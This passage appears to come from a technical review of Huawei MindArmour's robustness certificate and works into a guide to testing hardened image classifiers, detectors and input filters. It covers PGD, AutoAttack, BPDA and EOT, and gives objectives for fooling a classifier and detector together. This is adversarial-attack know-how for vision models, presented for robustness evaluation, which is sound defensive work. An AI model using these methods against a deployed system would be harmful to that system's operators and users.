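MindArmour's early stopping could make this worse. By default, the attack checks its progress every 50 steps and moves on to the next value of c if no image in the batch has improved. If the attack fails on an image, it returns the image unaltered, and the network usually classifies it correctly. This would fit a result in which the attack succeeds only on images the network is unsure about. It would not explain why the same attack reduced LeNet5's accuracy to 0.00%, unless only the ResNet50 model ended in softmax.

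A user can test these explanations in an afternoon by removing the softmax layer, turning off early stopping and setting the initial value of c to 1. Anyone who uses MindArmour to test their own models could easily mistake 64% accuracy under a well-known attack for robustness.

DeepFool has a similar problem. It also has no fixed budget, and Carlini and Wagner's own version succeeded on every image in both datasets. But MindArmour's version leaves LeNet5 with 30.81% accuracy and ResNet50 with 20.47%, and the certificate uses both figures as pass marks.

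### Missing budgets

Huawei states a limit on how much an image may change for only three of the eleven attacks. For the others, it gives only settings such as the number of steps. Some of these are designed to keep the change small rather than within a set limit. For those, a reader would need the average size of the changes, which the tables don't include. The library's defaults supply a few of the missing limits. For instance, the genetic attack changes each pixel by at most 0.15 unless the user sets another limit.

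The attacks cannot be ranked without their perturbation budgets, the limits on how much each attack may change an image. On LeNet5, salt-and-pepper noise appears much stronger than PGD, leaving 3.18% accuracy compared with PGD's 11.52%. Random noise can outdo a gradient attack if it is allowed to change enough of the image, but a person would notice it.

Where there is a budget, it may be too large. The natural evolution strategy attack has a budget of 0.5. If that budget is on the same scale from 0 to 1 as MindArmour's other budgets, the attack could turn every digit into a uniform grey square. Huawei's threat definition requires an altered image to look the same to a person, but none of the pass marks checks for this.

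### What the defence tests leave open

Huawei tests each defence only with the attack used to train it, so its CIFAR-10 scores for FGSM and PGD training are not directly comparable. The FGSM-trained network reached 60.41% accuracy under FGSM, and the PGD-trained network reached 43.55% under PGD. The FGSM-trained network also had slightly higher clean accuracy. But the PGD-trained network had the harder test, since on the undefended ResNet50, FGSM left 15.98% of images correctly classified and PGD left none. The tables contain no result for an FGSM-trained network under PGD, the combination in which Mądry and colleagues found that robustness could vanish.

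The PGD test has only five steps. Each covers half the budget, so a pixel can reach the limit in two steps, and Huawei mentions no repeated runs from different starting points. A longer attack would probably lower the 43.55% accuracy, as it did in tests by Mądry and colleagues.

Low accuracy under a different attack would not necessarily mean a failed evaluation, though. The marks apply only "under the same prerequisites", meaning the same network, data, budget and number of steps. If the laboratory ran PGD with 50 steps and the accuracy fell to 20%, the product would not have missed the 34.84% mark, because that mark applies to the five-step test. The security target also sets no required accuracy for adversarial examples from other AI frameworks, which the laboratory used in the penetration test that Brown describes.

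Huawei also does not state whether it computed new adversarial examples against the defended network or reused the old ones. The tables suggest reuse, because they list the undefended network's accuracy under attack among the preconditions, as if a fixed set of altered images already existed. MindArmour's tutorial also reuses the old examples.

The CIFAR-10 figures, by contrast, suggest that Huawei tested with new examples. The defended network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its clean accuracy on examples replayed from an undefended copy, whereas Huawei's PGD-trained ResNet50 scored 43.55%, about 40 points below its clean accuracy. The comparison is not conclusive, because Huawei hardened the same network that it had attacked earlier, and old examples may work better on a retrained network than on a separate one. The results for digits don't help distinguish the two tests, since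 the defended LeNet5 stays above 93% in either.

Several other details are missing:

- the number of test images. With 1,000 images, chance alone could move the 43.55% by about three points in either direction, and with 10,000 by about one.
- whether the images used for training and testing were separate. In the tutorial, they were not.
- whether the budget applies to the training, the attack or both. Huawei gives one value per test, and it never matches the default of the training class.

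All the figures come from two networks and very small images. Huawei defends the use of standard networks and datasets as common practice for framework products. This is fair, because a framework has no single model to test. But a customer with large medical images cannot infer from these tests what accuracy to expect.

### The case for a loose mark

A laboratory checking whether a library works as described needs to allow some deviation from 43.55%. Adversarial training involves random choices, and different processors round numbers differently, so two correct runs of the same program can produce networks with different accuracies.

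The marks are useful as a check of this kind. If a programming error made MindArmour's PGD class train on unaltered images, the resulting ResNet50 would probably stay close to 0% under PGD, far below the mark of 34.84%. LeNet5 would stay near 11.52%, far below its mark of 75.14%. A gradient with the wrong sign would very likely make the models miss their marks too.

Huawei does not explain why the tolerance is 20%, and reports no repeated runs to show how much results vary. A developer could base the tolerance on that variation. For example, if ten training runs gave an average accuracy of 43.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a pass mark three standard deviations below the average would be 42%. With a pass mark of 34.84%, a defence would still pass if a fault lowered its accuracy by eight points.

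Even a tight pass mark would confirm only that the library reproduces its stated result. Whether 43.55% is enough depends on what happens when the model is wrong. A photo-sorting app might tolerate that many errors under attack, but a system that screens uploads for banned content probably could not, because an attacker can keep trying different images.

### The tables for 1.2 and 1.9

The tables for MindSpore 1.2 contain the same tests, settings and formulas. Of the 18 attack results, 15 are identical to those for 1.9, including all nine for white-box attacks. The other three are black-box results:

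| Attack | Network | Accuracy in 1.2 | Accuracy in 1.9 | Threshold in 1.2 | Threshold in 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | LeNet5 | 8.95% | 7.86% | 27.16% | 26.29% |
| PSO | ResNet50 | 23.75% | 23.60% | 39.00% | 38.88% |
| HopSkipJump | LeNet5 | 12.13% | 11.25% | 29.70% | 29.00% |

All three attacks became slightly stronger, and their thresholds became slightly stricter. Huawei does not say why, but the cause could be changes to the code or random variation.

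The identical white-box results are not suspicious in themselves, because FGSM involves no random choices and should give the same result every time on the same saved network. The defence tests include new training, so Huawei most likely copied the eight matching accuracies, although fixed random settings could in theory produce the same match. The eight pass marks are also identical, including the one with the slip.

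When SGS Brightsight repeated the tests on version 1.9, the results only had to beat these older pass marks. If PGD training had become worse between the versions and ResNet50 reached only 35% accuracy under attack, the product would still have passed, and the security target would still show 43.55%.

Measuring again for each version would not solve this on its own. If the new measurement were 35%, the formula would lower the next pass mark to 28%, so a defence could get worse with each certificate without ever failing. A buyer comparing versions should ask for the accuracies the laboratory measured on each one.

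## Testing adversarially trained models

Huawei's pass marks show at most that MindArmour's training classes reproduce Huawei's own results on two networks. Anyone who hardens a different model has to measure its robustness themselves. The procedure is the same for a model from any toolkit:

1. Write down the threat model before running anything: the kind of budget and its size, what the attacker knows, and whether every wrong answer counts or only a particular one.
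2. Finish the training, freeze the model and measure its clean accuracy on images that played no part in the training.
3. Generate adversarial examples against the frozen model itself.
4. Run PGD with more and more steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling.
5. Add attacks that work differently, such as one with another loss function, one that needs no gradients, and examples transferred from other models.
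6. Count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both unaltered and under every attack.

The clean accuracy in step 2 is more informative when compared with that of an undefended model with the same architecture, but most papers leave this comparison out. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares hardened CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of 8/255, to undefended networks with the same or a similar architecture. The hardened models' clean accuracy averaged 87.5%, about 7.6 points lower.

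Step 4 matters because a short attack can flatter a model by several points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes a series of tests of one hardened CIFAR-10 network, again with a budget of 8/255:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.10% |
| FGSM | 62.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.75% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 30 steps | 51.78% |
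| Worst case for each image over all the tests above | 50.38% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | 49.10% |

Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the network's accuracy by another 2.2 points, so 20 steps were too few. A simple rule is to keep doubling the number of steps until this causes hardly any new misclassifications, then do the same with the number of random starting points.

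### Counting an image as robust

In that series, 100-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack left almost the same accuracy, but the worst case for each image was about 1.4 points lower. The attacks had fooled the network on partly different images. An invented test with ten images shows how large this effect can become:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
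| Unaltered | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| PGD | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| PGD with another loss | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack without gradients | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 70% |
| All of them | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 30% |

The model's robust accuracy is 30%, because an attacker can try all three attacks on each image. Its average accuracy across the three attacks is 63%, and its lowest accuracy under any single attack is 60%. The attack without gradients is the weakest, but it is the only one that makes the model misclassify image 4. Image 10 counts as a failure because the model misclassifies it even without an attack.

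The rule also saves computing time. Once an attack has succeeded on an image, the tester can leave that image out of all later attacks.

### Why FGSM training can look better than it is

Models trained on FGSM examples are the clearest reason to test with several attacks, because they can do well under FGSM and still fail under PGD. Researchers took about four years to work out how this happens.

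Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained networks on one-step adversarial examples made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper is the source for MindArmour's FGSM class, and MindArmour alters half of each batch, as the paper does. One network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of images altered by FGSM with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to recognise.

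Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so it adds a simple pattern that the network learns to recognise as a clue to that label. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that ignore the correct label or take many steps, so they advised against using FGSM to evaluate robustness. MindArmour's tutorial and the certificate's requirements both use FGSM to test models trained on FGSM examples. The effect is probably small on handwritten digits, since an older digit classifier leaked only 79 labels in 10,000 at the tutorial's perturbation limit of 0.3.

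A second network was trained on one-step examples that push an image towards the class the network rates least likely, which avoids label leaking. It reached 74.5% accuracy against that one-step attack but 3.0% against a version with many small steps, where an undefended network reached 1.8%. These many-step examples rarely transferred. Of those that fooled one network, 13% also fooled a separately trained copy, compared with 56% for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that this gave the network some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

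Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, attacked a network of this kind again and found that even its robustness to one-step attacks was misleading. Its error rate on unaltered images was 22.0%, and the budget was 16:

| Attack on the hardened network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One gradient step, computed on the network itself | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on an undefended network | 36.3% |
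| Two gradient steps, computed on the network itself | 58.3% |
| A small random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the network should do at least as well as one who works from a different network, but here the white-box attack did worse because of gradient masking. One-step training rewards a network whenever the one-step attack fails. The attack can fail because the network has stopped making errors near the training images, or because the loss curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. In the second case, the adversarial examples still exist. A small random step takes the attack out of the sharply curved region, and the gradient becomes useful again.

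Training also made the hardened network a poor source of adversarial examples, which supports this explanation. One-step examples computed on it gave an undefended network an error rate of 31.1% instead of 39.2%.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It uses adversarial examples made on other networks, which training the network cannot weaken. The method lowered the highest error rate on transferred examples from 40.8% to 33.4%, but it did not protect the network against multi-step white-box attacks.

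In 2020, a third study showed that small details of FGSM training can decide whether it works at all. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
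| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training with a suitable start and step size came within five points of PGD training and took about 12 minutes instead of 69. With the wrong settings, it gave no protection, and this difference did not show in the clean accuracy.

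Wong and colleagues named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed around the 13th pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped. A developer who watched only FGSM accuracy would have thought the training had just improved.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start does not prevent the collapse and helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller. The paper proposed GradAlign, a training penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction throughout the budget. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) covers several later remedies, including learned starting points and perturbations carried over from earlier passes, but describes the mechanism as still poorly explained.

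Anyone who uses an FGSM training class should therefore run PGD on a few hundred held-out images after every pass through the training data. If the accuracy collapses, the developer can go back to the last good version, though stopping early lowers accuracy on unaltered images. When Wong and colleagues stopped their first training method early, the network reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD but only 71.14% on unaltered images.

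Huawei's FGSM-trained ResNet50 was much less accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, so it does not show the suspicious jump in FGSM accuracy. Only a PGD test could rule out a collapse in its robustness.

### AutoAttack

Testers who choose their own attacks and settings can choose weak ones, by accident or on purpose. AutoAttack removes most of that choice. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), and its settings are the same for every model and dataset. It has four parts:

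| Part | How it works |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss |
| Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | Pushes the image towards particular wrong classes, using a loss that ignores the scale of the logits |
| Targeted FAB | Searches for the smallest change that gives a particular wrong class |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients |

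The second part deals with a common form of gradient masking, in which very large logits make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another. In its simplest form, it is

DLR = −(z_correct − z_best other) / (z_largest − z_third largest)

With logits of 6, 4 and 2, where the first class is correct, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all logits by 100, the loss is still −0.5, so the attack can continue as before.

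AutoAttack applies the worst-case rule to its four attacks. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

AutoAttack's fixed settings also let developers tune a defence, knowingly or not, until it resists its attacks. AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence being tested, so an unusual defence should still be tested with an adaptive attack.

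### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack under the same budget. The leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted test. *RobustBench* describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites outsiders to submit better attacks.

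The best CIFAR-10 model for a budget of 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel's count in July 2026 included no model on this leaderboard from after 2024, so the record has stood for some time.

| Model on RobustBench | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
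|---|---|---|---|
| Record holder, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| ResNet-50 from the Robustness library | 87.03% | 49.25% | 49.25% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues | 83.34% | 43.21% | 43.21% |
| Small network with certified robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
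| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second and third rows show why the last column matters. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator to a trained network that blocks small variations in its internal values. This raised the record in the AutoAttack column by about 1.6 points, and Bunzel lists the resulting model as the most robust for CIFAR-10. But an attack that substitutes an approximate gradient for the operator lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without MeanSparse. The neural ODE model's accuracy fell seven points when testers added examples transferred from the model it was built on.

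For the certified network, at least 32.24% of the test images are proven robust to any attack within the budget, and 32.64% withstood AutoAttack. The true robust share must lie between these two figures, so AutoAttack was within half a percentage point of the worst case on this network.

A five-step PGD result such as the certificate's 43.55% does not belong in this table, because AutoAttack would very probably lower it, and only running the test would show by how much. The figure is still useful as a likely upper limit. It puts Huawei's ResNet50 at least about six points behind the ResNet-50 from the Robustness library and 30 behind the record. Much of the larger gap comes from the record-holding model's size and additional training data, which a toolkit's training class does not provide.

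A perfect score would not be a sensible target. In a small study, the record holder's developers showed people AutoAttack images, and they labelled only about 90% correctly, because even a perturbation budget of 8/255 had changed roughly one image in ten so much that it no longer fitted its original label.

### Signs of a failed attack

High accuracy under attack can mean a strong model or a broken attack. A checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 asks testers, among other things, to use adaptive attacks, apply a diverse set of attacks and verify that they have converged, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it. Several results should make a tester suspicious:

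| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under attack than on unaltered images | Label leaking or a fault in the attack |
| One gradient step does more damage than many | Gradient masking or a badly chosen step size |
| Transferred examples or attacks without gradients do more damage than white-box attacks | Gradient masking |
| Some images stay correct even with an unlimited budget | A fault in the attack or its connection to the model |
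| Accuracy rises when the budget grows | A fault in the attack or the test |
| Accuracy still falls when the number of steps doubles | An attack that has not converged |

The fourth result matches Huawei's Carlini–Wagner test on the undefended ResNet50, where the attack failed on most images although it had no fixed budget.

Software can run some of these checks. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) developed six indicators that automatically detect problems while a gradient-based attack is running, and a procedure for fixing each problem. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas and found two kinds of failure in many popular attack implementations. *Auto-ART* (2026), a software tool, screens models for gradient masking and for differences between white-box and black-box results before the main test.

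Automatic thresholds can miss real problems. *Auto-ART* uses a threshold of 0.15 for the difference between white-box and black-box results. If this means 15 percentage points, the network that Tramèr and colleagues examined would have passed, because its highest error rate on transferred examples was 14.2 points above its white-box error rate. Any case where the black-box attack clearly does better is worth investigating.

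### The same attack in different toolkits

Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. The implementations came from six libraries, including ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks, and from the inventors' own code. It did not include MindArmour.

All the implementations attacked the same five CIFAR-10 models. A smaller selection, which left out some that had done poorly there, also attacked four ImageNet models. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each model, Cinà and colleagues drew a curve of accuracy against budget and measured the area under it, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They also built an ideal attack by taking the smallest successful change that any implementation had found for each image. An implementation's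 score, called optimality, is

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

Here A is the area for the implementation, A* is the area for the ideal attack, and B is the area if no attack had any effect. If B is 9, A* is 3 and A is 4.5, the optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An implementation that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

The differences between versions of the same attack were large:

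| Attack and budget type | Dataset | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, L1 | CIFAR-10 | Original code: 90.9% | ART: about 26% |
| Auto-PGD, L∞ | CIFAR-10 | Original code: 97.5% | ART: 77.5% |
| Auto-PGD, L∞ | ImageNet | AdvLib: 97% | Original code: 39.1% |

The L1 budget in the first row limits the sum of all pixel changes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats that drop from 90.9% to 26% without mentioning that it applies to L1, which makes ART's version look worse for ordinary per-pixel tests than it is. One cause was that ART's version started by default from five random points instead of one and used up its allowance of passes before it could try smaller budgets. A tester with no limit on passes would see a smaller difference. On ImageNet, the original code did badly because it used the cross-entropy loss, whereas AdvLib used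 DLR.

Other results look more like faults. ART's version of DeepFool fooled CIFAR-10 models on only 84.9% of images under the L2 norm, even with no limit on the size of the change. Torchattacks' version stopped with an error if a label had an unexpected value. MindArmour's DeepFool also left many images correctly classified in Huawei's tests, so the problem affects more than one library.

A toolkit's own attacks are a poor test of its defences, since the same developers may have made the same mistake in both. PGD training uses the library's attack to generate training examples, so a faulty attack would produce a weaker defence and then fail to reveal the weakness.

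As a safeguard, testers can use attack code from a second source and check it on a model with a known result, such as one of the many that RobustBench offers for download. If the measured robust accuracy is well above the published figure, the test setup needs fixing before anyone uses it on a new model. For a MindSpore model, the tester may first have to rebuild the network in PyTorch, copy the weights and confirm that both versions produce the same logits for the same images.

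### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a model for one kind and size of perturbation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that the protection may weaken when the attack differs from the one used in training. Kurakin and colleagues saw this with one-step training, where a network trained at a single perturbation size became robust only at that size. FGSM always makes the largest change allowed, so testing with it only at the training size would miss smaller changes that fool the network.

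A better test reports accuracy over a range of budgets. Minimum-norm attacks can provide these figures in a single run because they search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 brightness steps, where 0 means the model misclassified the original image. Accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4 steps, 40% at 8 and 20% at 12.

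Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 hardened models in this way under four norms, including norms the models had not been trained against. Rankings depended heavily on the budget. Moving it away from RobustBench's standard value shifted 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places under L2. A buyer who compares two models at only one budget could choose the one that is less robust at another.

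Their sets of attacks also let the tester choose how much computation to use, and using more can only tighten the estimate. With 12,000 passes per image, the sets came at least as close to the best known result as AutoAttack did on all 13 held-out models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. The gains under L∞ were mostly a fraction of a percentage point, so AutoAttack remains a good choice for an ordinary per-pixel budget. The newer method is most useful for the other norms, including L0, for which AutoAttack has no standard test.

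Testers should choose additional tests for a product based on what an attacker can do. If users upload their own image files, an attacker can change a few pixels strongly as easily as all of them slightly, so the tests should include L0 and L2 budgets as well as the one used in training. Testers should report each result separately, because a model can resist attacks under one norm and fail under another.

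## Testing detectors and input filters

A hardened model is a single network that a tester can attack directly. Detectors and input filters work together with a classifier, so the tester has to attack the whole chain:

1. Assemble the filter, detector and classifier exactly as they will run in the product, set every threshold and then leave the chain unchanged.
2. Run honest inputs through it that played no part in setting the thresholds. Record the false alarms and the accuracy, with and without the module.
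3. Generate adversarial examples against the classifier alone and replay them on the chain. A module that fails here needs no further testing.
4. Attack the whole chain with an adaptive attack that uses full knowledge of every part.
5. If real attackers would not know the module's parameters, train a separate copy of the chain, attack the copy and replay the results on the original.
6. Count a success for the attacker only if the image is within the budget, the detector accepts it and the classifier gets it wrong.

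Steps 3 to 5 follow *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which tested ten detectors against attackers with no, full and partial knowledge of the defence. The paper measures the average L2 distance the attacker has to move an image, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The more a defence increases this distance, the more it helps. Like many studies of detectors and filters, it sets no perturbation budget.

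### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

To deal with a detector as well as the classifier, the tester adds a third term to the objective of the Carlini–Wagner attack:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′) + d · max(D(x′) − τ, 0)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, D(x′) the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold above which it flags the image. The attack tries different values for the weights c and d. The classifier's part is

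ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

where t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, Z stands for the logits and κ for the lead that this class should have over the others. A larger κ gives adversarial examples that survive more interference but are easier to see.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the current image scores 0.7. The last term is then 0.2 · d, and the attack changes the image to lower the score. Once the score falls to 0.5, the term is zero and only the other two matter.

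Another option is to treat "adversarial" as an extra class. For a classifier with N classes and a detector that flags an input when D is above 0, Carlini and Wagner define a combined network G:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · (largest Z(x)ⱼ)

If the largest ordinary logit is 8 and D is 0.25, the extra class has a logit of 10, so G chooses it. If D is −0.25, the extra class has a logit of 6, so G chooses the ordinary class. A standard attack that makes G choose a wrong ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

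A poorly chosen attack objective can make a detector look more effective than it is. One of the ten detectors runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and flags inputs on which the predictions vary. When the attack targeted the combined network G, this detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a score that gave the attack poor gradients, wrote a different objective and succeeded on 98% of images.

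### Getting a gradient through a filter

Many filters remove the gradient that a gradient attack needs. For example, a filter that turns each pixel black or white (0 or 1) outputs 0 for a pixel value of 0.40 and also for 0.41, so the gradient is zero.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces the filter f with a similar, differentiable function g, but only for computing the gradient:

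∇ₓL(F(f(x)), y) ≈ J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(F(z), y), evaluated at z = f(x)

F is the classifier and J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g. The simplest stand-in, which ART uses by default, is g(x) = x. J_g is then the identity matrix, so the attack uses the gradient at the filtered image directly. In the example, suppose this gradient indicates that brightening the pixel would raise the loss. Six PGD steps of 0.02 then move the pixel from 0.40 to 0.52, and the filter's output jumps to 1.

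AdverTorch's *Attack, Defense, and BPDA* demonstrates the method on the library's own filters. The tutorial uses an ordinary LeNet-5 for handwritten digits, and protects it with JPEG compression at quality 10, a reduction to 5 bits and a 3 × 3 median filter, in that order. It then makes two attacks:

| | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack on the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Method | PGD | PGD with BPDA |
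| Stand-in for the filters | – | g(x) = x |
| Budget | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Steps | 40 steps of 0.01 | 1,000 steps of 0.005 |

The code replays the first set of adversarial examples through the filters and then attacks the protected classifier, as in steps 3 and 4 of the procedure. MindArmour's tutorial stops after the replay. Adding BPDA takes two lines, one to wrap the filters and one to join them to the classifier.

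The tutorial is incomplete as a test because it covers only five images and shows their predicted labels without calculating accuracy. A tester should run it on the full test set, check that more attack steps don't lower accuracy further, and measure how much the filters reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Compression at quality 10 changes an image a lot, so g(x) = x is a rough approximation and a closer one might work better. The code also contains a disabled line that loads an adversarially trained LeNet-5. With that line enabled, the script would test whether the filters make this model more robust.

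Attacks other than BPDA can also defeat such filters. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports two attacks on a filter that reduces images of digits to 1 bit. The first attacked the classifier without the filter and checked after each step whether the filtered image also fooled it. The second used a technique called Gumbel-Softmax to search over the reduced images. Both succeeded on every image, but the average distance from the original image was 3.86 for the first and 7.49 for the second, so testing with only the second would have made the filter seem nearly twice as strong.

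### Averaging over randomness

Some modules make random choices each time they run. ART's total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels, and MindArmour's RegionBasedDetector draws random points around the input. A change that works for one random choice may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which also comes from Athalye and colleagues, looks for a change that works on average:

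maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ L(F(t(x + δ)), y) ]

The average E is over the random versions t of the filter. In practice, the attack draws K versions at each step and averages their gradients:

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(F(tₖ(x + δ)), y)

Averaging the gradient over K random draws of the filter reduces its noise by a factor of the square root of K, so 16 draws cut the noise to a quarter. If the filter also blocks gradients, the tester applies backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) within each draw.

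*Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that researchers typically use about 10 to 30 draws and argues that this can be too few. It also argues that an attack should count as successful only if it fools the defence's average prediction. If a product makes a fresh random choice for each query, an attacker can also succeed by retrying. An adversarial example that works on 20% of tries has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries. The test report should therefore give the success rate per try and for the number of tries the product allows.

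The objective that beat the dropout detector was of this kind and summed the loss over several fixed random versions of the network. The detector still did better than the other nine. It increased the required distance on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, although people could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for further work. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they use it in a principled way. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that, in earlier work, random defences were effective against black-box and gray-box attacks but not white-box ones.

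### Published tests of the shipped designs

Researchers have attacked most of the designs that toolkits ship. In the table below, the figures for detector networks come from the ten-detector study, those for colour reduction and median filters from He and colleagues, and the rest from Carlini and Wagner (2017), *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

| Shipped module | Design tested | Attacker's success | Average distance without → with the defence |
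|---|---|---|---|
| MindArmour's ErrorBasedDetector and DivergenceBasedDetector | MagNet | 99% on digits, 100% on CIFAR-10 | 1.64 → 2.25 on digits, 0.30 → 0.45 on CIFAR-10 |
| ART's detector on inputs | Detector network on inputs | 100% on digits | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| ART's detector on one layer | Detector network on inner layers | Complete defeat on CIFAR-10 | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| ART's Gaussian augmentation | Training with Gaussian noise | 100% on both | 2.04 → 2.66 on digits, 0.56 → 0.66 on CIFAR-10 |
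| Colour reduction in ART and AdverTorch | 1 bit on digits, 3 bits on CIFAR-10 | 100% on both | 1.38 → 3.86 on digits, 0.214 → 0.945 on CIFAR-10 |
| Median filters in ART and AdverTorch | 3 × 3 on digits, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10 | 100% on both | 1.38 → 1.29 on digits, 0.214 → 0.205 on CIFAR-10 |

None of these studies ran the toolkits' code, and a shipped module may work better or worse than the version in the paper. The results are therefore a reason to expect failure and a guide to choosing an attack, but they do not replace a test of the product.

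Tests with weak attacks greatly overstate how well detector networks work. The detector network that reads the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which at this stage was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, the detector networks that read the input had to flag 40% of unmodified images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence evaded all ten detectors in the study. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

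A detector can do well on MNIST's handwritten digits because of a quirk of the dataset. One of the ten methods looks for unusual values in the parts of an image that normally vary least. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of those images are almost always black, and attacks tend to brighten them slightly. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no difference for it to detect.

Blurring, which AdverTorch offers in several forms, follows the same pattern as the median filter. A 3 × 3 averaging filter corrected 80% of adversarial examples made without accounting for it. Once the attack treated the blur as an extra layer of the network, the changes needed to fool the network were no larger than without the filter.

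An attack can make a module that rebuilds images add to the damage it is meant to repair. APE-GAN, a generative network that tries to remove perturbations, failed on every image when Carlini and Wagner attacked it together with the classifier. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before APE-GAN rebuilt them and 5.8 after. Alibi Detect's auto-encoder also passes a rebuilt image to the classifier, so its test should include the same joint attack.

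#### The origin of ART's Gaussian augmentation

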